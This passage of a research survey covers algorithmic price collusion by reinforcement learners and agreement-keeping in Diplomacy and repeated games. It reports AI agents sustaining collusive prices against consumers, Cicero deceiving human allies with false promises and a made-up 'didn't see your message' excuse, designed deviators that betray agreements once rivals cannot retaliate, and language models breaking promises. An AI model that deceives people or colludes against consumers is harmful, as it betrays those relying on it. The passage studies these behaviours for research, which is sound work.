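Entry and exit also affected the equilibrium result. Agents best-responded in fewer than 10% of sessions with entry and exit, punishments were mild, and a sizable fraction of price cuts were profitable.

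### Genuine and apparent collusion

Prices may also stay high simply because the agents have not discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and co-authors later called this spurious collusion, to distinguish it from genuine collusion, which punishment sustains. Only genuine collusion can be an equilibrium, because in spurious collusion an agent could gain by cutting its price.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) reports a clear case of spurious collusion. Its two agents sold identical goods, had no memory and ignored future profits, so neither could punish the other or be deterred by punishment. The cost was 2, the monopoly price was 10, and the highest equilibrium price was 2.13. After about 4,600 rounds, the agents had settled at a median price of 8.34, and the lowest price in 100 runs was 5.06.

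At a price of 8.34, each agent serves half the market and earns 3.17. Either agent could charge 8.24, serve the whole market and earn 6.24. It would earn this in every later round as well, because its rival would not react. The agent misses this opportunity because it learns only about the price it charges. It may have tried 8.24 when the rival was charging less, sold nothing, and lowered its estimate of the profit from that price. Once it settles at 8.34, it never corrects the estimate.

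Asker and colleagues then let the agents calculate, after each round, what every other price would have earned. All 100 runs reached a price of 2.13 after about 105 rounds. Knowing only that lower prices attract more customers also reduced prices a good deal, and more effectively than random experimentation did. When agents had a memory and valued future profits, the extra information made prices much lower, but they stayed above the competitive level. Asker and colleagues conclude that punishment explains only part of the high prices in such markets.

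Other critics focus on exploration. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that Lambin found high prices among Q-learners without memory and attributed such results to sellers experimenting at the same time. When two sellers try a low price in the same round, both see low profits, and neither learns what it would have earned by undercutting alone. Abada and Lambin also blame imperfect exploration. Bichler and colleagues report that in related work by Abada and co-authors, collusion disappeared when Q-learners explored enough.

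High prices may disappear under heavy exploration for two reasons. More exploration helps agents discover profitable price cuts, which would end spurious collusion. But it also disrupts genuine cooperation, as when win-stay, lose-shift stops being an equilibrium because the players err too often. The disappearance of high prices therefore does not show that they were spurious.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that both kinds of collusion can arise from Q-learning. Suppose all estimates start at zero and every seller happens to charge the same high price in each round of experimentation. That price then has the only positive estimate, so the sellers keep charging it after experimentation ends and never try undercutting. This path has a positive probability, for which the paper gives a lower bound, but a bound based on one path does not show that the outcome is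 common. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration can decide which price the sellers end up charging.

Chica and colleagues find that always charging the high price is an equilibrium only if that price is an equilibrium of a single round, because otherwise a rival can gain by undercutting it. They also identify sets of estimates that make sellers play grim trigger, which is subgame perfect if the sellers are patient enough.

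These objections show that a high price is poor evidence of equilibrium. They are less damaging to Calvano and colleagues' main result, because the best-response calculation would have revealed an overlooked price cut. The gain from switching to a best response would have been almost 100% in Asker and colleagues' memoryless market, compared with 0.2% in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment.

### Training time and the choice of algorithm

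Calvano and colleagues' agents typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Hettich calculated in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) that 850,000 rounds would take more than three years even at 30 price changes an hour. At one change an hour, they would take 97 years.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, saw no immediate reason for alarm, and their case concerns more than speed. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* points out that the competing firms must all use the same algorithm with the same settings and the same set of prices, and must start it at the same moment. Yet the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried outperformed Q-learning. Firms that nevertheless stayed with matching Q-learners would, they suggest, need an explicit cartel agreement.

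In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replied to the objection about speed by testing soft actor-critic, a newer method that uses neural networks. After each batch of observations, it updates its estimates for the prices it has charged and for similar prices. Frick ran 100 sessions of 50,000 rounds, each equivalent to about six years of hourly prices. The average profit gain was about 30%, well below the 85% that Q-learners reached.

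Frick then forced each agent to undercut for one round. In 36% of the tests the cut was unprofitable, and the rival punished it before prices gradually recovered. In the other tests the gain was usually tiny. Across all tests, the median gain was 0.003% and the mean was 0.06%. These figures are averages over 100 rounds, so a mean gain of 0.06% equals 6% of one round's profit. As with Radner's near-equilibria, averaging a gain over a longer period makes it look smaller.

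The test is also easier to pass than Calvano and colleagues' calculation, because it tries one deviation instead of finding the most profitable one. Of the one-round price cuts that were unprofitable, 17% became profitable when Frick repeated them for five rounds. In addition, 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and undercutting could gain little. The share of unprofitable cuts is therefore evidence of collusion only alongside high prices and visible punishment.

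Faster learning can also produce spurious collusion. Another common method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds, but Frick found that its agents charged high prices whatever the rival did.

The choice of algorithm is a separate problem. Two algorithms that learn an equilibrium may still not form what Clifton and Riché call a learning equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues let two firms choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of their Q-learners. They simulated all one million pairings of 1,000 settings and measured average profit over 40,000 rounds, including those in which the algorithms were still learning.

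In the only equilibrium, both firms chose an exploration rate of about 28% and a discount factor of 0.22, and prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The pairings with the highest joint profit were unequal, with at least one firm exploring heavily. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that prices stay high only if designers coordinate their settings. They add that reducing exploration over time is not a best response, though firms in their main experiment could choose only constant rates.

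Their answer depends on counting profits during training. A firm that trains its algorithm in simulation, or expects to use it for many years, cares more about profits after training. *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) reaches a different conclusion, using a model in which two companies also compete in the design of their Q-learners. It finds that this competition is not enough to prevent collusion, although exploration did hamper collusion in equilibrium in its simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that slightly more complex agents, which learn to model their rivals' behaviour, can overcome the problem of rivals exploiting colluding algorithms. None of these studies shows that a colluding algorithm could withstand every alternative a firm might choose.

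### Removing the threat of punishment

If punishment sustains collusion, preventing algorithms from punishing should undermine it. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, do this by changing what an agent learns to maximise. They compare the agent's choice of prices after its rival has cooperated with its choice after the rival has defected. If μ(a) and ν(a) are the probabilities of price a in the two cases, the difference between them is

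½ Σ |μ(a) − ν(a)|.

Sivachandran and Paleja subtract from the agent's reward a multiple of a score for how differently it prices after cooperation and after a price cut. The score is 0 for an agent that always charges the same price and 1, the maximum, for an agent that charges 1.78 after cooperation and 1.54 after a price cut.

Any collusive equilibrium based on punishment provably requires a minimum difference, equal to the per-round loss that punishment imposes on a deviator divided by the range of possible payoffs. With a large enough penalty, no such equilibrium can be a resting point of the learning process. The proof assumes two players and a sufficiently reliable way of recognising defection.

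The penalty does not affect sellers that charge high prices unconditionally, because the difference it penalizes is already zero for them. It therefore could leave spurious collusion in place, although it removes genuine collusion. To address this, Sivachandran and Paleja also push the agents' estimates towards competitive behaviour. Experiments support this step, but they have no proof that it works. In simulations, the full method substantially reduced collusion, whether the agents chose prices or quantities.

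### Evidence from real markets

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, studied people and algorithms selling in the same simulated markets. With two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). They had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software, and they compared margins before and after adoption. Local monopolies served as a control, because software that raised margins only by judging demand better should have raised them there too.

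Bichler and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in local duopolies where both stations had adopted the software, but did not change in monopolies. According to Frick, margins also did not change significantly when a station adopted the software but its nearby competitors did not. This suggests that the software weakened competition between stations.

The increase took a couple of years, which is consistent with gradual learning. But Frick notes that people in another petrol market took about as long to learn to collude. The stations changed prices about once an hour. At that rate, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would have needed many decades to learn to collude, and Frick's agents about six years. If the stations' software did learn to collude, it must have learned faster than either, started with some training, or used a different method.

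The study cannot show whether the stations' strategies were an equilibrium. Margins would rise in the same way if the software punished price cuts, if it had not learned that they were profitable, or if its designers had programmed it to follow competitors' prices. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know how each station's software would have responded to price cuts that did not occur, and how much a station could have earned with a different strategy.

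Sivachandran and Paleja cite similar findings among online sellers of over-the-counter medicines and on e-commerce marketplaces. They also cite the lawsuit that the US Department of Justice brought against RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software, which recommends rents to landlords, helped them coordinate rent increases. RealPage announced a settlement in 2025. The case is weak evidence about independent learners because the alleged coordination ran through one company's product. Sivachandran and Paleja also report that researchers have observed collusive behaviour in agents built on language models. But high prices alone don't show whether those agents are at an equilibrium either.

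Authorities may be able to test for collusion more easily in software than in people. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies could subpoena a pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market. They could then force price cuts and calculate best replies, as Calvano and colleagues did with their own agents.

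## Diplomacy: agreements, betrayal and sanctions

In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, researchers build agents that break agreements and count how often these agents win. They do this because nobody can calculate the best reply to a trained Diplomacy agent. Calvano and colleagues could do so for a trained pricing agent because it faced only 225 situations.

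### A game with one winner

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power's armies and fleets. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first player to hold 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players talk in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and the rules don't bind them to anything they said. They need to talk because equally strong units block each other. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither succeeds unless another unit, such as one in Picardy, supports it. The supporting unit can belong to a different player, so two allies can take ground that neither could take alone.

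However, as Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare Diplomacy*, players in the standard game can gain only at the expense of others. Allies can agree to a draw, but if either wants to win, the alliance has to end before the game does. The seven players cannot all gain by cooperating, as the two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can when they each earn a steady 3 points per round.

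*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of legal actions per turn in Diplomacy at between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴, compared with fewer than 100 in chess. With this many actions, programs can't work backwards from the end of the game to find an exact equilibrium, so they have to approximate. For example, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) used regret minimisation to look one turn ahead in the version of the game without negotiation. Any measured deviation gain in Diplomacy is therefore the largest among the deviations that somebody has tried, and a better deviation may exist.

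### Choosing agreements by simulation

Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind started with agents that could play Diplomacy but not communicate. The agents used one neural network to suggest plausible moves and another to estimate each player's chance of winning. Both networks had learned from human games and then through reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues froze the networks and added two protocols for making contracts about the next turn.

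Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace, which means that neither side may attack the other's units, enter or hold its supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it. An agent decides whether to propose peace by sampling many possible next turns with and without the contract and checking whether its average estimated chance of winning is higher with the contract.

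Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every move both sides will make next turn. Each agent can propose one contract to each other player, and then chooses a single contract it has proposed or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a greedy proposal is likely to fail. The agents therefore rank contracts by the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose each side has a 14% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises these chances to 20% and 15% scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 17% scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agents prefer the second contract, although the first adds more in total. Their estimate of the no-deal outcome also accounts for deals either side could make with someone else.

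Kramár and colleagues first made contracts binding and ran 10,000 games for each mixture of agents. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Each negotiator's advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

### Breaking agreements and punishing it

They then let agents break their contracts, and compared six types.

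| Agent | After making an agreement | After a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | keeps it | carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | moves as if it had agreed to nothing | carries on as before |
| Conditional Deviator | breaks it whenever that raises its estimated chance of winning | carries on as before |
| Binary Negotiator | keeps it | makes no more agreements with that partner |
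| Sanctioning Agent | keeps it | tries to lower that partner's chance of winning |
| Learned Deviator | keeps it until a favourable moment, then acts as a Conditional Deviator | carries on as before |

The Simple Deviator does not use the information in the contract. The Conditional Deviator uses it by assuming that its partner will make the agreed moves and looking for the best reply to them. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. An agent whose partners always keep their word therefore has a very large deviation gain.

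The two defensive agents respond only to broken agreements that they were party to, and their response lasts until the end of the game. In this they resemble grim trigger more than tit-for-tat. A Sanctioning Agent i that has been betrayed by j chooses the move that maximises

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, which gives harming the deviator the same weight as helping oneself.

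Both defences worked against Conditional Deviators. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, although deviators could still win more often when only a few players refused to deal with them. Sanctions were more effective. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, which takes at least four of the seven seats, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. A population that already sanctions can therefore keep out agents that cheat at every opportunity. While everyone is honest, defensive agents play exactly as Baseline Negotiators do, so the defence puts them at no disadvantage.

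### A deviator that waits

A Conditional Deviator breaks agreements for even a slight gain, so it provokes sanctions early in the game. Kramár and colleagues designed the Learned Deviator to be more patient. It keeps all its agreements until the first turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below a second threshold.

The measure of retaliation is the smaller of two numbers: the strongest contract partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of all players other than the deviator and that partner. A weak partner can do little harm, while one far ahead of everyone else already has good reason to hold the deviator back, so the deviator loses little by provoking it.

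To find the best thresholds, Kramár and colleagues tried a grid of values, with over 40,000 games for each pair. One Learned Deviator played against six Sanctioning Agents. The best settings gave these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
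| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Under Mutual Proposal, the deviator broke about one agreement in 500. Because it waits until it is in a strong position to break an agreement, its high share of wins afterward does not show that breaking agreements helps that much.

The overall advantage is a better guide to the deviation gain. If all seven players sanction and every game has one winner, each wins 14.3% of the time. An agent that switches strategy and wins 1.7% more often than each of its six opponents wins 14.5% of the time, a gain of 0.2 percentage points, or about 1.5% of its payoff. This is more than the 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents typically lost by not playing a best reply, but less than the 3.5% that a player can gain against win-stay, lose-shift at the standard payoffs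 and δ = 0.9.

The estimate is rough because chance alone could shift a ratio based on 40,000 games by nearly 3% in either direction, and picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate the advantage. However, a two-threshold rule is a crude way to plan a betrayal, so a cleverer deviator might gain more.

These late betrayals resemble defection in the last round of a game of known length. A Diplomacy player doesn't know which turn will be the last, but can see when its opponents are becoming too weak to respond. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

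### Who pays for the punishment

Suppose B has betrayed A, and A can choose between two moves. The first gives A a 20% chance of winning and B a 30% chance. The second gives A 18% and B 20%. An agent that only wanted to win would choose the first. A Sanctioning Agent subtracts B's chance from its own, which gives −10 for the first move and −2 for the second, so it chooses the second. This lowers A's chance by 2 percentage points and B's by 10, and the five players who were not involved gain those 12 points between them.

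Everyone who makes honest agreements benefits when potential deviators expect sanctions, but only the betrayed agent hurts its own chances of winning by imposing them. It would do better to stop making agreements with the deviator and otherwise play to win. While nobody breaks agreements, an agent that would never sanction does as well as the others, so such agents can spread unnoticed, as in an indirect invasion. Once some agents start breaking agreements, those that never sanction have an advantage over sanctioners.

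Retaliation sets a player back less in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than in Diplomacy, because answering defection with defection both protects the player and punishes the defector. A small, steady number of defectors therefore helped the retaliators in Tkadlec and colleagues' simulations. In Diplomacy, defectors may instead hurt sanctioners, because punishing each betrayal sets them back further.

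Kramár and colleagues examined two ways learning might change a population of Sanctioning Agents. The agents might start breaking agreements, or they might stop sanctioning because it puts them at a disadvantage. They found that the population is near an equilibrium but not completely stable under learning. The second change is more dangerous, because if most agents stopped sanctioning, Conditional Deviators could again win two or three times as often as honest agents. A Learned Deviator that faces sanctioners gains little and keeps nearly all its agreements.

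They contrast this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they say may have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium. By the standard used here, such an equilibrium is fully stable only if players sometimes make mistakes, because otherwise indirect invasions are possible. The contrast still holds, since a patient player among tit-for-tat players gains nothing by deviating in normal play, while an agent among Diplomacy sanctioners apparently gains a little.

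Bachrach and Kramár suggest that agents may need to play many games against the same opponents, or have a system for tracking reputations. Either could benefit an agent that gives something up to sanction others, since opponents would be less likely to betray it in later games. Every game started afresh, so neither the Learned Deviator nor the Sanctioning Agents had any effect on later games to consider.

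### Rewarding disarmament

Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules so that all players can do well at the same time. In Welfare Diplomacy, each winter a player receives points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own points. A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year. If it disbands four units, it earns 4 points but has only one unit left to defend five centres.

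Mukobi and colleagues analysed a small board to show that disarmament can be an equilibrium. Each player starts with one home centre and can take one neutral centre beside it, and all the neutral centres border one another. The plan is for every player to take their neutral centre, wait until the winter of year k, and then disband all units. If anyone deviates, the others take that player's centres. With at least six players and a game of T years, this is a Nash equilibrium for every k except T − 2. When k = T − 2, a player can rearm and seize enough undefended centres before the others have time to retaliate.

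Everyone earns more if they all disarm earlier, but cheating is then harder to punish. If all players keep their units until the last winter, the only deviation to worry about is disarming too soon, which armed neighbours can punish by occupying the empty centres. If all players disarm in the first year, a cheat can rearm and invade undefended territory, and the others must then rearm and coordinate a response.

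The proof does not cover subgame perfection, so the players might not want to carry out the punishment. A player loses a point every year for each new unit it builds, so it may prefer to leave the punishment to others, although capturing a centre makes up for some of the loss. The players may also want different equilibria. When Mukobi and colleagues made two players share one neutral centre, each preferred the equilibrium in which it got the centre.

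Language models then played ten-year games on the full board, with the same model in all seven seats and three rounds of messages per turn. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, measured by the geometric mean of the players' points. Many other models did no better than a program that moved at random.

Mukobi and colleagues tested whether a player could exploit this cooperation. Their exploiter behaved like a GPT-4 player until the others had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed. It then used a program trained for standard Diplomacy to conquer its neighbours. Once it held more than ten centres or only two years remained, it disarmed and collected points. A single exploiter gained from this strategy. When two exploited the same game, the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter did, because they had to divide the conquered territory. Mukobi and colleagues ran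 only one test for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Mukobi and colleagues' language models kept disarming while their neighbours attacked, failed to organise joint countermeasures, and still described the exploiters as peaceful. They had reached the high payoffs of mutual disarmament without the threat of punishment that makes it an equilibrium, whereas Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms had learned to punish. In a similar sample game from *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for testing language models, the player agreed non-aggression pacts in the first year and disbanded two units that winter, following the other powers' example. Mukobi and colleagues' models date from 2023 and had no special training in the game, so their failure to punish is weak evidence about newer models.

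### Cicero's alliances with people

Meta's Cicero (2022) was the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level, negotiating in ordinary English. Its developers trained it to send messages that matched its intended moves, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found deception in its game transcripts. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to help England defend it. Park and colleagues argue that this was not just a change of plan, because Cicero made the promise after planning the attack. In another game it broke a non-aggression agreement with a human player and said it had expected the human to attack first, the same reasoning that unravels cooperation in a game with a known last round.

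Cicero could also betray an ally without making a false promise. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes the method in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Cicero generated possible messages that were honest about its plan, and a filter then removed any that would harm its position. When the plan was to attack an ally, the filter removed them all, so Cicero sent the ally nothing. After a move that annoyed an ally it still wanted, Cicero often began the next talks by claiming it had not seen the ally's message in time. People usually accepted this excuse unless they had heard it from Cicero before.

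Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero and people broke promises. In each of 24 games, two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. A program compared the moves players promised in their messages with the moves they made.

| Sender and recipient | Messages containing a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% |
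| Human to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% |

Cicero thus appears to have kept its word more often than people did. These figures are shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise, so they cannot be compared with the Learned Deviator's rate. The detection program was right in only about half of the cases it flagged, and it could not detect betrayal by silence. People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

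The players also marked their own lies. They lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players lied more to Cicero because they thought it would not hold a grudge. If so, people respond to the prospect of punishment much as the artificial deviators do. But the evidence is mixed, because people broke slightly fewer detected commitments to Cicero than to one another.

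Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 by chance. Their success owed little to diplomacy. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres on average, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Agreements had helped Kramár and colleagues' negotiators far more, but those agreements were exact and, in that test, binding.

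An agent that could detect a likely betrayal in advance could refuse the agreement, which would reduce the need for sanctions. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's estimates of future rewards to judge whether an offer was too good to be true. They calculated what the recipient would gain if the offer was genuine, what it would lose if the sender betrayed it, and what the sender would gain if the recipient complied. A classifier combined these figures with the wording of the message. When it flagged a human's message as a lie, it was right about 95% of the time.

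### Promises made by language models

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One language model identified the promises and another judged whether the next moves kept them. The models broke between 35% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises, but the rate depended heavily on the type of promise.

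| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence may explain part of the pattern, because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it must write a correct order to support another unit. Duffy and colleagues report that the models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. The high rates of broken promises therefore do not show that the models expected to gain by breaking them.

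A separate experiment tested how easily a model can be persuaded to drop its hostility toward another player. One model played Turkey, and Mistral-Small played the six other powers, all of which regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one round of talks to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies won Mistral-Small over more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy did. A threat of lasting sanctions is not very credible if an apology can end them.

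Staying on good terms with other players may also lower a player's score. OpenAI's o3 did so even as its army grew, and with talks it scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be chance. Without talks, its lead rose to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, its alliances lasted because it passed up a deviation gain. But the benchmark used only 20 games per model, and nobody has tested whether o3 would have scored more by betraying the same allies.

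## Populations of language-model agents

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives before it responds. Playing a game does not change the weights, so the language models in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games did not learn as a Q-learner does. Such agents can still adapt, and the meaning of "stable" depends on how they adapt.

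Within a game, the prompt usually includes the moves so far, so an agent can respond to its partner. Cooperation is then stable if it resumes after a defection. Over many games, users can copy the prompts or written strategies that earn the most. Cooperation is stable under this kind of selection if cooperative strategies keep their share when new ones arrive. Developers can also train the weights further on the payoffs, and cooperation is then stable if it survives the training. Most studies keep the weights fixed, so there is little evidence on further training. In the opponent-shaping experiment with language models, further training taught one agent to exploit another that had at first cooperated.

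### Selection among strategies that models write

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a method that Willis and co-authors introduced in 2025. In this method, a language model writes complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in English, and a model then translates them into programs. Four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese laboratories.

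The strategies then competed in populations of 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and used a randomly chosen strategy with that attitude in every match. A match lasted 1,000 rounds at the standard payoffs. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and a run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude. Some populations began with four agents with each attitude, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. In the noisy versions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

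If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so aggression would take over 33% or 67% of the time. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended all aggressive and all cooperative, in that order, when the prompt described the game directly. The rest ended all neutral.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
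|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 49 | 24, 40 | 12, 47 | 60, 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 49 | 20, 39 | 24, 38 | 61, 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 42 | 31, 35 | 36, 32 | 63, 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 53 | 14, 47 | 22, 38 | 52, 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9, 47 | 42, 29 | 37, 33 | 75, 13 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1, 46 | 44, 28 | 19, 43 | 77, 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2, 49 | 28, 35 | 17, 44 | 59, 24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8, 49 | 35, 35 | 45, 28 | 72, 14 |

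Without noise, aggressive agents took over much less often than expected by chance. With an equal start, noise helped aggressive agents for every model and prompt. The effect was largest for Qwen3-Max, whose aggressive strategies never cooperated. Without noise, its cooperative strategies stopped cooperating with them almost immediately and lost very little. With noise, the cooperative strategies probably punished one another too, as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake.

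Each run stopped once one attitude had taken over, so the winners never faced newcomers. The published payoffs still allow a partial check of whether aggressive newcomers would have done better. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative agents averaged 2.98 per round against one another, while its aggressive agents averaged 1.89 against the cooperative ones. Without noise, the same ordering holds for all eight models and all three prompts. On average, therefore, an agent in a cooperative population could not gain by becoming aggressive.

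That is a weak test of equilibrium, because the aggressive strategies were often poor. Claude's aggressive strategies earned less than its cooperative ones against either type of partner. When the prompt asked Claude to criticise and rewrite its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 2.82 against cooperators. They then took over in 23% of runs that started with equal numbers of each type, up from 2%, and in 59% of runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12%, so some of the cooperative strategies' success depended on weak competition. Neither study calculated a best reply. Where two programs cooperate in all 1,000 rounds, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies did, either could raise its average payoff by at least 0.002 per round by defecting in the last round.

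The design also rules out most indirect invasions, because an agent's offspring inherits its attitude but not its particular strategy. An unusually lenient strategy therefore cannot spread by chance and allow defectors to invade. Drift can occur only between attitudes. Chance largely decided whether cooperative or neutral agents took over, since they nearly always cooperated with each other and earned almost the same.

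In *Not a Monolith*, GPT-5.4 Mini translated every laboratory's strategies so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison. As a check, a different model retranslated about a tenth of them. The share of runs that ended all aggressive changed by at most four percentage points in the direct-prompt condition, but the most common outcome switched between cooperative and neutral in five of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

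### Larger groups and a steady supply of newcomers

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants played strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user chose a model and whether to ask it for a collective or a selfish strategy. After every generation, users could copy both choices from a peer with a higher payoff. Each choice also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random, which introduced newcomers throughout each run, with about 5,000 such changes over 2,000 generations.

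The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64 and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64, so a player who withholds it gains 0.5 per round in the smaller group and 0.97 in the larger. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit only if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

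| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest. Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64, perhaps partly because of anonymity. Tit-for-tat punishes one defector, but a player who stops contributing to a group of 64 to punish a defector also hurts everyone else.

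The small-group results are less favourable to cooperation than they look. In the common-pool game, 56% of users ended up collective, only slightly more than the 50% that random changes alone would produce. Selection in that game mainly favoured one model, Gemini, which ended with 84% of users, split almost evenly between collective and selfish attitudes. Even Gemini's selfish strategies kept welfare high in small groups.

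Willis and colleagues describe populations that fluctuate around a resting point, and they report averages over the last 100 generations. Those averages would not reveal cycles like those García and van Veelen traced. As in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiments, users copied an attitude instead of a specific strategy, so a single profitable exploiter could not spread. Selection was also fairly weak. A user copied a peer about 52% of the time when the peer's payoff was higher by a tenth of the possible range, and about 48% of the time when it was lower by the same amount. The strength of selection affected the results, but larger groups were more likely to have a bad outcome at every strength tested.

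Cooperation can also change over generations without being selected. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donation game for ten generations. The higher-scoring half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. But newcomers might have written more or less cooperative strategies regardless of which agents survived. The 2026 study includes a comparison group without selection, which can distinguish this possibility from the effect of selection.

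### Programs that read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let agents see each other's strategies. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other's before choosing its moves. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

Cooperation can be an exact equilibrium even when everyone knows which round is the last, if the programs can read each other's code. Suppose both players submit a program that always cooperates with an exact copy of itself and always defects against anything else. Each earns 3 per round. If one player changes their program to defect in the last round, the two programs no longer match, so the other program defects from the start and the player who made the change earns at most 1 per round.

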